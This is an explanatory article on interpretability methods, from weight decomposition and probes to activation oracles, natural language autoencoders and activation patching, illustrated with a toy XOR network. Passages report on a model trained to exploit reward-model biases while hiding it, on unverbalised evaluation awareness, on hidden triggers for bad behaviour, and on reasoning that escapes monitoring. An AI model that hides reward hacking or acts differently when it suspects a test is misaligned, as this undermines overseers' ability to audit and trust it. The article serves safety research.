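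The effect of the adversary is clearest with the text "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a search for the fewest subcomponents that preserve this prediction. Without an adversary, six were enough, and their roles appear simple. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

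When an adversary could choose how much of the rest of the network to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they can't suppress the other computations that would produce different words. Repeating the search with an adversary gave a set of 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The account with six subcomponents is intelligible, but it is further from what the network does than the account with 150, which nobody has fully explained.

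The small sets still suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them, which the researchers hadn't assumed. For "The prince lost", the same search also found six subcomponents, but the four linked to "prince" were less specific to one gender. When the researchers ran the princess sentence on this second set, the model predicted "his".

An accurate reading of the weights should also make it possible to edit them. The researchers chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed the vector it writes to make the model finish every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method, given 947 examples, did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had picked emoticons because so few subcomponents seemed to be involved.

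### Decomposing less of a model, or a larger one

Full decomposition takes so much computing power that nobody has applied it to a large model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights that a model uses on a chosen kind of input. One extra component per matrix, the catch-all, absorbs everything else. On the chosen inputs, the method adversarially removes the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to perform the computation without it. On ordinary text, the method leaves the catch-all in place, which makes the subcomponents less likely to interfere with unrelated computations.

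They first used VPD's four-layer model and chose CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the compute needed for the full decomposition. A model built from these alone predicted CSS much as the original did, but it failed on every other language tested, including English, where it mostly repeated "the".

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested the method by editing a 12-layer model that had learned two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found subcomponents specific to each line and swapped the vectors that two pairs of them write. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little change on other text. The decomposition was never trained to make such swaps work, so this is stronger evidence that the method finds real mechanisms than its reproducing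 the original output. But these lines are short, memorised and extremely common, and most of what a model has learned is probably harder to isolate.

The method also gave similar subcomponents from two random starting points. Full decompositions are less consistent. Between two VPD runs on the same model, the best-matching vectors had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. Some of the detail in a full decomposition therefore comes from the run rather than the weights.

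In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) instead studied a larger model, Qwen-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a sparse dictionary of activations alongside the decomposition and ties each latent to one weight component, which is switched on exactly when that latent is active. Training also compares the components' output with that of the original matrix, so the error signal doesn't have to travel back through the later layers.

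The tests covered one matrix in each of three models. In one test, a language model received four text examples on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. For Qwen-3-8B's components, its answers were correct 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. Deleting the ASPD components linked to a particular feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random ones, while the figure for VPD was 0.9.

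ASPD gets these results partly by dropping VPD's requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that unneeded ones be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their components only have to reproduce what the matrix does to the activations it receives. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their scheme, and a transcoder reinterpreted in this way scored 60% on the Qwen test. Scaling up therefore meant moving back towards learned dictionaries, which brings back the doubt about how much of the result comes from the second model.

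Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 main matrices of GPT-2 small, an older language model. To find connected components, they multiplied the virtual weight between each pair by a measure of how strongly the two are active on the same text, which removes links between components that are not active together. In the eighth layer, for example, a component that reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox connects to one that writes features for news in general.

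### Networks trained to have few weights

All of these methods start from a network that was not trained to be readable. Another option is to train one that is easier to read. In the OpenAI study *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited how many weights could be nonzero during training, to as few as about one in a thousand. One way to enforce such a limit is to reset all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Each neuron then connects to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, and the weights needed for a simple task form a circuit small enough to draw.

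For a fixed total number of weights, a model with more zeros is worse at predicting text, although larger models offer a better tradeoff between sparsity and ability. Reading a sparse model also explains only that model, and the models people use are dense. Gao and colleagues have tried coupling a sparse model's activations to those of a dense model so that the sparse model can stand in for the dense one. Small circuits can also be misleading. Turner and colleagues report that Drori (2026) repeated the training method and found circuits that looked clear but were not faithful to what the model computed.

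Sparse models make it practical to examine weights one at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters by setting it to zero and finding the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to pick out those places. For one weight in Gao's model, which is trained on Python code, the best function checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

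To score a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule holds. The share of the damage that this repairs is the rule's recovery:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_original) / (L_deleted − L_original)

Each L is the loss of the corresponding model. They then restored the weight only where the rule doesn't hold, which should repair almost nothing. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule repaired at least 75% of the damage and the opposite rule at most 25%. The rule also had to hold at no more than half of all positions, because a rule that is always true would otherwise get a perfect score.

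The rule for "import" and "from" repaired 100% of the damage, and its opposite repaired none. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules on new text to check that they did more than summarize the text they came from, and then required them to pass reliably on ten more samples. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten samples |
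|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Without the new text, a fair number of the dense models' weights would have seemed interpretable. Nearly all of these failed the strictest test, so their rules had described the sample rather than the weights. Far more of the sparse models' weights passed. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12 to 31%, so the figure depends on how strict the test is. Changing the language model that wrote the rules also moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the four models stayed in the same order.

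Some of the rules gave more detail than a description of the whole neuron would. For example, one neuron in Gao's model is active on numbers and could reasonably be labeled "detects digits". The separate rules for its nine non-zero incoming weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

If we use squared error as the loss, the scoring can reject a correct rule and accept wrong ones, even in the XOR network. For h2's outgoing weight of −2, the rule "both inputs are on" is perfect, because deleting that weight spoils only the answer for (1, 1). Deleting h1's outgoing weight spoils every answer except the one for (0, 0), so the correct rule is "at least one input is on". That rule fails the test because it holds for three quarters of the inputs, and the limit is half. The wrong rules "the first input is on" and "the second input is on" both pass, because each holds for exactly half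 the inputs and repairs 83% of the damage.

Even a correct rule would leave most of the weight's role unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their method finds when a weight matters but not what it computes. Knowing that a weight matters at "import" and "from" doesn't reveal whether it makes a library name more likely, makes something else less likely, or prepares information for a later layer.

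## Writing a description, and what the describer brings to it

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested rules written as Python functions, each of which either holds or doesn't at a given position in a text. Most descriptions of a network's parts are in ordinary language, and connecting them to the parts requires a second model, usually a small classifier or a language model. Researchers train this second model too, and it can infer things on its own. The more it can infer, the weaker its success is as evidence about the network.

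### Probes

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Training one takes four steps.

1. *Labels.* Researchers pick a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and collect examples with known answers.
2. *Activations.* They run the network on the examples and record the activation vector a at one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. *Training.* Gradient descent fits the probe. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes p = σ(w·a + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the yes examples and low for the no examples.
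4. *Testing.* The probe classifies new examples, and the researchers report its accuracy.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a basic objection to reading much into that accuracy. The network computes its activations R from the input S alone, so R can't hold more information about a property T than S does:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

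If no two inputs produce the same activations, the two sides are equal. The activations for a sentence then hold exactly as much information about nouns as the sentence itself. The same would be true of a random network that produced different activations for every sentence.

In the XOR network, the two inputs and the hidden layer each carry 1 bit of information about the XOR. The inputs also carry 1 bit about the first input, but the hidden layer carries only half a bit, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) land on the same point. The hidden layer therefore carries less information than the inputs, but XOR is easier to read from it. A linear probe on the hidden layer gets all four cases right, while one on the inputs gets at most three.

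How easily information can be read from a network depends on the probe used to read it. A probe with its own hidden layer could learn XOR from the raw inputs, and it would then be computing the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels have nothing to do with language, so accuracy on them shows how much the probe can memorise. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

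A control task for the XOR network labels each of the four inputs by coin toss, so there are 16 possible labelings. In eight of them, (0, 1) and (1, 0) get the same label, and a linear probe on the hidden layer can label all four inputs correctly. In the other eight, the probe must get one of that pair wrong, so its best possible accuracy is 75%. Averaged over all 16 labelings, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%.

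| Probe | What it reads | Accuracy on XOR | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | the inputs | 75% | 96.9% | −21.9 |
| With its own hidden layer | the inputs | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Linear | the hidden layer | 100% | 87.5% | 12.5 |

The second probe predicts XOR perfectly, but it predicts coin tosses just as well. Hewitt and Liang found something similar in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Larger probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as linear ones, but were much less selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were also slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective, so which layer seems to represent parts of speech better depends on the measure used.

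Selectivity doesn't show what a network uses. A linear probe for "at least one input is on" also scores 100% on the hidden layer, so it has the same selectivity of 12.5 points, although the network never computes that property.

Contrary to Hewitt and Liang, Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of how much information a layer holds. That is sound advice if we want to measure the amount of information. But an interpretation is usually about what the rest of the network could use, and the rest of the network can do only limited computation on a layer's output.

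In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov directly measured the effort of reading labels from activations. Suppose a sender has to transmit 1,000 yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. With a probe, the sender transmits a first batch in full, both sides train the same probe on it, and each later label takes only −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the right label. If the probe reaches p = 0.95 after 100 labels, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. A probe that needs 500 labels to reach the same accuracy brings the total to 537 bits. Voita and Titov found that this measure separated trained networks from random ones in cases where accuracy barely did.

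### Labels written by a language model

A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. Automatic labelling starts from a neuron or a latent (an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary). A program collects the passages on which it is most active, a language model writes a description based on them, and a second model tests whether the description predicts the activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more out of 1.

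Their score comes from simulation. A model predicts from the description alone how active the neuron is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests that need less computation. In detection, the model predicts which passages activate the part. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some words marked and predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate it. The description "travel writing about San Francisco" might pass detection for a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, since many of the passages that activate the latent are travel writing, but it would be little help in judging whether the right words are marked.

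A simulation score is easy to calculate for h1, whose activations in the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 2. For example, the description "at least one input is on" predicts 0, 1, 1 and 1.

1. Subtract the mean from each list. The activations become −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the predictions become −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25.
2. Multiply the matching numbers and add the products: 0.75 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.
3. Divide by the product of the two lists' lengths, √2 × √0.75 = 1.22. The score is 0.82.

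| Description of h1 | Predictions | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| the number of inputs that are on | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| at least one input is on | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 100% |
| both inputs are on | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.82 | 50% |
| the first input is on | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 75% |

Detection can't distinguish the first two descriptions, because it doesn't measure how strongly a part is active. Simulation gives the second and third the same score, although they differ on half the cases. Even "the first input is on" gets 0.71, although h1 responds the same way to the first and second inputs. A wrong description can therefore get a score that would look respectable in a paper.

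The scores also depend on which inputs are sampled. If people only flipped the two switches together, all four descriptions would score 1. The choice of examples also affects what the describer writes. The strongest example for h1 is (1, 1), and a language model shown only this case could reasonably write "both inputs are on". Goodfire's figure of 95%, for neurons in a Qwen model, is a detection score against random text, so it would also fail to expose a description that was right about when a neuron is active but wrong about how strongly.

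### From inputs to outputs

These scores all concern what activates a part. If we change h2's outgoing weight from −2 to 2, the label "both inputs are on" remains perfect by every test above, but the network now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 0. The label doesn't describe h2's effect on the output. Similarly, the automated description of the Llama neuron that pushes the output towards "John" leaves out the name.

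In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) generated labels from the tokens that a part of the network makes more likely. These labels predicted the part's effect on the output better than labels based on inputs did, and combining the two kinds worked best overall. To choose neurons for their safety applications, Shone and Dunlap likewise used the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and its automated description, together with a readout of the words it makes more likely.

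Such readouts come from tools called lenses. In its last step, a language model scores every token by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies W_U to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This works only if the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and in early layers the result is mostly noise.

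The J-lens, mentioned earlier in connection with neurons, replaces the missing layers with an estimate of what they do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced it, starts from the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the activation h at layer ℓ, a matrix that describes how a small change in one spreads to the other. It averages this matrix over a thousand prompts, and over the current and all later positions in each, to get a single matrix J. The readout is then

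lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are those that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which occurred in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens can therefore show words that a reader of the transcript wouldn't have. The paper also argues that the J-lens picks out a small shared workspace of concepts that the model can report and reason with. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at the company's request, distinguishes the set of combinations of J-lens vectors, which the paper calls the J-space, from the model's real "cognitive space", which the J-space is only meant to approximate.

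Averaging was a deliberate choice, meant to separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from what it does with that word in one context. But averaging can also hide an input's effect, as the XOR network shows if we let its inputs take any value between 0 and 1. A small increase in x1 raises y by the same amount when x1 + x2 is below 1, and lowers y by the same amount when the sum is above 1. If the inputs are spread evenly, these effects average to zero, so a lens built this way would indicate that x1 favours no output, even though x1 always affects y.

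Ayonrinde and Lindsey built an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's activations into clusters and estimates a matrix for each. Learned weights then combine these matrices, mostly by discarding clusters that give poor readouts. This reduces noise, but the result is still one matrix per layer, so it can't represent an effect that reverses depending on the context.

Every lens produces a list of tokens rather than a statement. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the full sentence wouldn't show whether it represents a goal, a belief or a supposition. A description needs grammar to make these distinctions, and recent methods provide it by training language models to describe activations.

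### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about the original's activations. The researcher inserts an activation vector where the oracle would normally receive a word, adds a question in English, and reads the answer.

The main difficulty is finding training questions with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a standard recipe with three parts. In the first, an instruction fixes some property of a conversation in advance, for instance that the assistant will talk about quantum mechanics, and the oracle answers questions about it from the activations. The second is a set of yes-or-no classification tasks, and the third is predicting the words just before or after the activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of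 the way through the model. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one H100 chip, and the researchers applied the same oracle to fine-tuned versions of the model without retraining it.

An oracle is far more powerful than a linear probe, so Pimentel and colleagues' objection applies to it more strongly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls the problem text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. Suppose we ask whether a model represents its user as a doctor. If the activation preserves the phrase "my patients", the oracle can infer that the user is a doctor, whether or not the model made that inference. Its answer could then be wrong about what the model represents, even though the user is a doctor.

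The way a question is asked can affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". The oracle tended to favour whichever option came last, so the researchers asked in both orders and averaged the results. Anthropic researchers who trained their own oracles found that simple rewordings changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. One of those oracles also confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks.

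A vague answer from an oracle is less likely to be wrong, but it is of little use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The confidence an oracle states when asked gives almost no information about whether its answer is right. Agreement among repeated answers is more useful, and some researchers sample several answers and keep only those that recur.

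An activation may also contain a concept that an oracle doesn't report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need questions with known answers, and nobody has the answers to the most interesting questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by grading a description on whether the activation can be rebuilt from it. Their method uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation.

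1. *Warm start.* The researchers cut passages off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarises each passage up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. *Description.* From here on there are no summaries. The verbalizer reads an activation h and writes a description z.
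3. *Reconstruction.* The reconstructor reads z and produces its estimate ĥ. The error is |h − ĥ|².
4. *Update.* The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the smaller the error, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from ordinary language.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

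Reconstruction can succeed even if the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, and in early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished system's descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction suffered only slightly, so little information is hidden in the exact wording. These tests wouldn't detect a consistent error, though. If the verbalizer always wrote "the user is Russian" for activity that marks stilted English, the reconstructor could learn to correct for it, whether the description was in English or French.

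The descriptions stay readable mainly because of the warm start, which is also where most of the describer's own contribution enters. Opus 4.5 never saw an activation. It was told to list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on what such a model "must be 'thinking about'". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' format, short paragraphs with headings, survived all the later training. Assumptions about what goes on in a language model could survive too, and would be much harder to spot.

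### How the descriptions were tested

Some claims in the descriptions are about the input, so a reader can check them, and many are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

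Claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several indirect checks. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions repeatedly said that the user was really a Russian speaker. The team therefore looked for training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer, and found some. These examples are good evidence for the descriptions because the verbalizer had no part in producing them.

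The researchers also tested the effect of editing descriptions. After Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse (and carrots to cheese), ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activity. When they added it strongly enough, the second line stopped ending in "rabbit", and about half the time it ended in "mouse" or "house", as intended. Inserting "mouse" might simply make mouse-related words more likely, so a second experiment provides stronger evidence. In a prompt that rewarded even numbers but asked for an odd one, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The effect is delicate and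 doesn't seem to appear when the same prompt goes through Anthropic's public interface.

The application that matters most to Anthropic is detecting evaluation awareness, where a model treats its situation as a test. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged the transcript if the description for any of them mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

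Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured rate of test awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tried. But rewriting also changes a prompt's style, so a verbalizer that inferred "test" from exam-like wording rather than from the model's suspicions would give the same result. In an experiment less open to this objection, the researchers kept the prompts fixed and added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rate only to compare evaluations. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time, and on one evaluation the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed.

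Another source of added content is the verbalizer's own memory, which it shares with the model it describes. In an auditing exercise, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on fabricated documents about biases in the reward models used for training, and had learned to exploit these biases while hiding that it did so. Agents with access to the verbalizer worked out the cause of this behavior without seeing any of the training data. Some descriptions named the fictitious Oxford study in the documents. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had the study in its own weights. It may have read the study off an activation, or the activation may have held only something like "chocolate in a recipe", one of the listed biases, and the verbalizer supplied the rest from memory. The description is almost equally useful to an auditor in either case, but what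 the activation meant is quite different.

### The December 2026 update

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking networks into components and explaining them completely. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its working.

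Lindsey notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. The team also investigates misbehaviour after it happens, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Methods that translate activity into text suit that kind of question, but natural language autoencoders made false claims in tests, which limits how far the answers can be trusted. Many errors are tolerable if the method only flags suspicions for someone else to check, but not if its interpretation has to stand on its own. The amount of computation also limits its use. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run on every token during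 a production model's reinforcement learning.

### Whether there are words for it

All these methods use existing language to express what they find. A probe needs a property that someone can label, a lens returns tokens from the model's vocabulary, and a verbalizer writes English prose. *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, 2025) argues that existing language isn't enough, because people and machines divide up the world differently. Some of a model's concepts will therefore have no human word, and some human words won't match anything in the model. A describer limited to existing words will pick the nearest one, and the reader can't tell how closely it fits the model's concept.

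They propose new words that are general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to mean something definite. As a demonstration, they taught a language model a new word for response length by training only the word's vector. Using the word in a prompt gave better control over the length of the answer. A second new word produced more varied answers.

Both words stand for things that people wanted to control, so they are examples of teaching human concepts to a machine. Teaching a machine's concepts to people is harder, though existing words are sometimes enough. The cat-and-car neuron seemed to have no simple description until Cammarata's team arrived at "V shape", which is ordinary English. The team had needed the right set of images to look at.

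In natural language autoencoders, up to 500 tokens of prose leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. This gap may overstate how much words can't express, because part of it could be material that the verbalizer left out or the reconstructor failed to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it possible that some information can't be verbalised. Their example is a model that may be unable to describe its hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even though other methods can detect the trigger in the activations. Adding a new word for such information wouldn't help a verbalizer that can't identify when to use it, and people would still have to learn the word's meaning from examples of where it applies.

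## Testing a description by changing the network

A probe or a description can be accurate about a part that the network never uses. Suppose we give the XOR network a third input, which is 1 when a radio in the hallway is on. We also add a third hidden neuron, h3, which copies that input but has an outgoing weight of 0. The label "the radio is on" predicts h3's activation perfectly, but y stays the same if we set h3 to a different value while the network runs. Changing a part this way is called an intervention, and it tests whether the network uses that part.

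Researchers intervene mainly by deleting part of the network, pushing its activity in a chosen direction, rewriting its weights, or copying activity from its run on one input into its run on another.

### Deleting a part

Ablation means removing a part or replacing its value, and the result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation sets the part to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. For h2, the average over the four cases is 0.25. Resampling ablation uses the part's value on another input, chosen at random. For h2, that value is 0 three times out of four and 1 otherwise.

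| Inputs on | Normal output | h2 set to zero | h2 set to its mean | h2 resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 or −2 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 |
| both | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 or 0 |

The average squared change in the output is 1 for zero ablation, 0.75 for mean ablation and 1.5 for resampling, so h2 looks twice as important under resampling as under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, h2 appears to matter only when both inputs are on. The other two methods affect the output in every case, because they sometimes subtract where the network wouldn't.

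Each method can put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. Mean ablation gives h2 a value it doesn't take on any of the four inputs. Resampling uses only values that occur when the network runs normally, but it can combine them in ways that never occur, such as setting h2 to 1 when no input is on. Zero is a natural choice for h2, which is usually 0, but it would be an unusual value for a neuron that normally stays near 5.

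A small effect from ablating part of a network doesn't prove that the part is unused. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that normally dormant parts of a language model can take over when researchers ablate an earlier part.

### Steering a model that plays Othello

Steering adds a fixed vector to a network's activations and lets the rest of the computation run. For example, adding 1 to h2 lowers y by 2 on every input. This shows how a direction affects the output through the later weights, but not whether the network uses that direction when it isn't steered. Steering is more informative when the researcher has already found a direction that tracks some property and can predict exactly how the output should change.

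The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by enclosing them in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "A4", with no board or rules included. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a model trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

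Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of each square's disc from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but such a probe can compute an answer that the network doesn't represent. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

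Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same model. When they labelled discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for black and white. The XOR network helps explain the difference. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. No linear probe can compute this XOR-type rule from the two facts separately.

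The new directions also made the intervention simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. In 1,000 test positions, they counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed, judging legality by the altered board.

| Intervention | Errors after changing a disc's colour | Errors after erasing a disc |
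|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence about role, because the researchers specified in advance which moves should appear and disappear. Some of the altered boards can't arise in legal play, so the model can't have memorised the right responses to them.

The board explains only part of how the model finds legal moves, though. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later research as showing that the model first updates its board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may have shortcuts for crowded boards. Steering still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors, so an intervention can show that a model uses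 a representation without showing that it uses only that representation.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces part of a network's activity on one input with the same part of its activity on another. It can test a whole proposed algorithm.

Suppose someone suggests that the XOR network works as follows. Variable A is true if at least one input is on, variable B is true if both are on, and the output is 1 if A is true and B is false. The proposal assigns A to h1 and B to h2, so an h1 of 0 means false and an h1 of 1 or 2 means true. As before, a lamp lights when y is above 0.5. To test the claim about h1:

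1. Run the network on a source input, say (1, 1), and record h1, which is 2.
2. Run it on a base input, say (0, 0), but set h1 to 2 and leave h2 at 0. The output is 2, so the lamp lights.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. A becomes true, B stays false, and the output is 1.
4. Compare the results. Both say that the lamp is lit, so this swap counts as a match.

If every such comparison matches, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, with N for the network, A for the algorithm, x for an input, I for an intervention and τ for the translation from network states to algorithm states, it is

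τ(N(x, I)) = A(τ(x), τ(I))

If an algorithm correctly describes the network, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Real networks rarely match the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The XOR network has four possible base inputs and four possible source inputs, and we can swap either of two neurons, which makes 32 interventions. The table compares three interpretations, the third of which correctly describes the comparing network. The first interpretation's algorithm outputs the count minus twice B, and the other two algorithms output 0 or 1.

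| Interpretation | IIA, judged by the lamp | IIA, judged by the exact value of y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 counts the inputs that are on; h2 means both are on | 100% | 100% |
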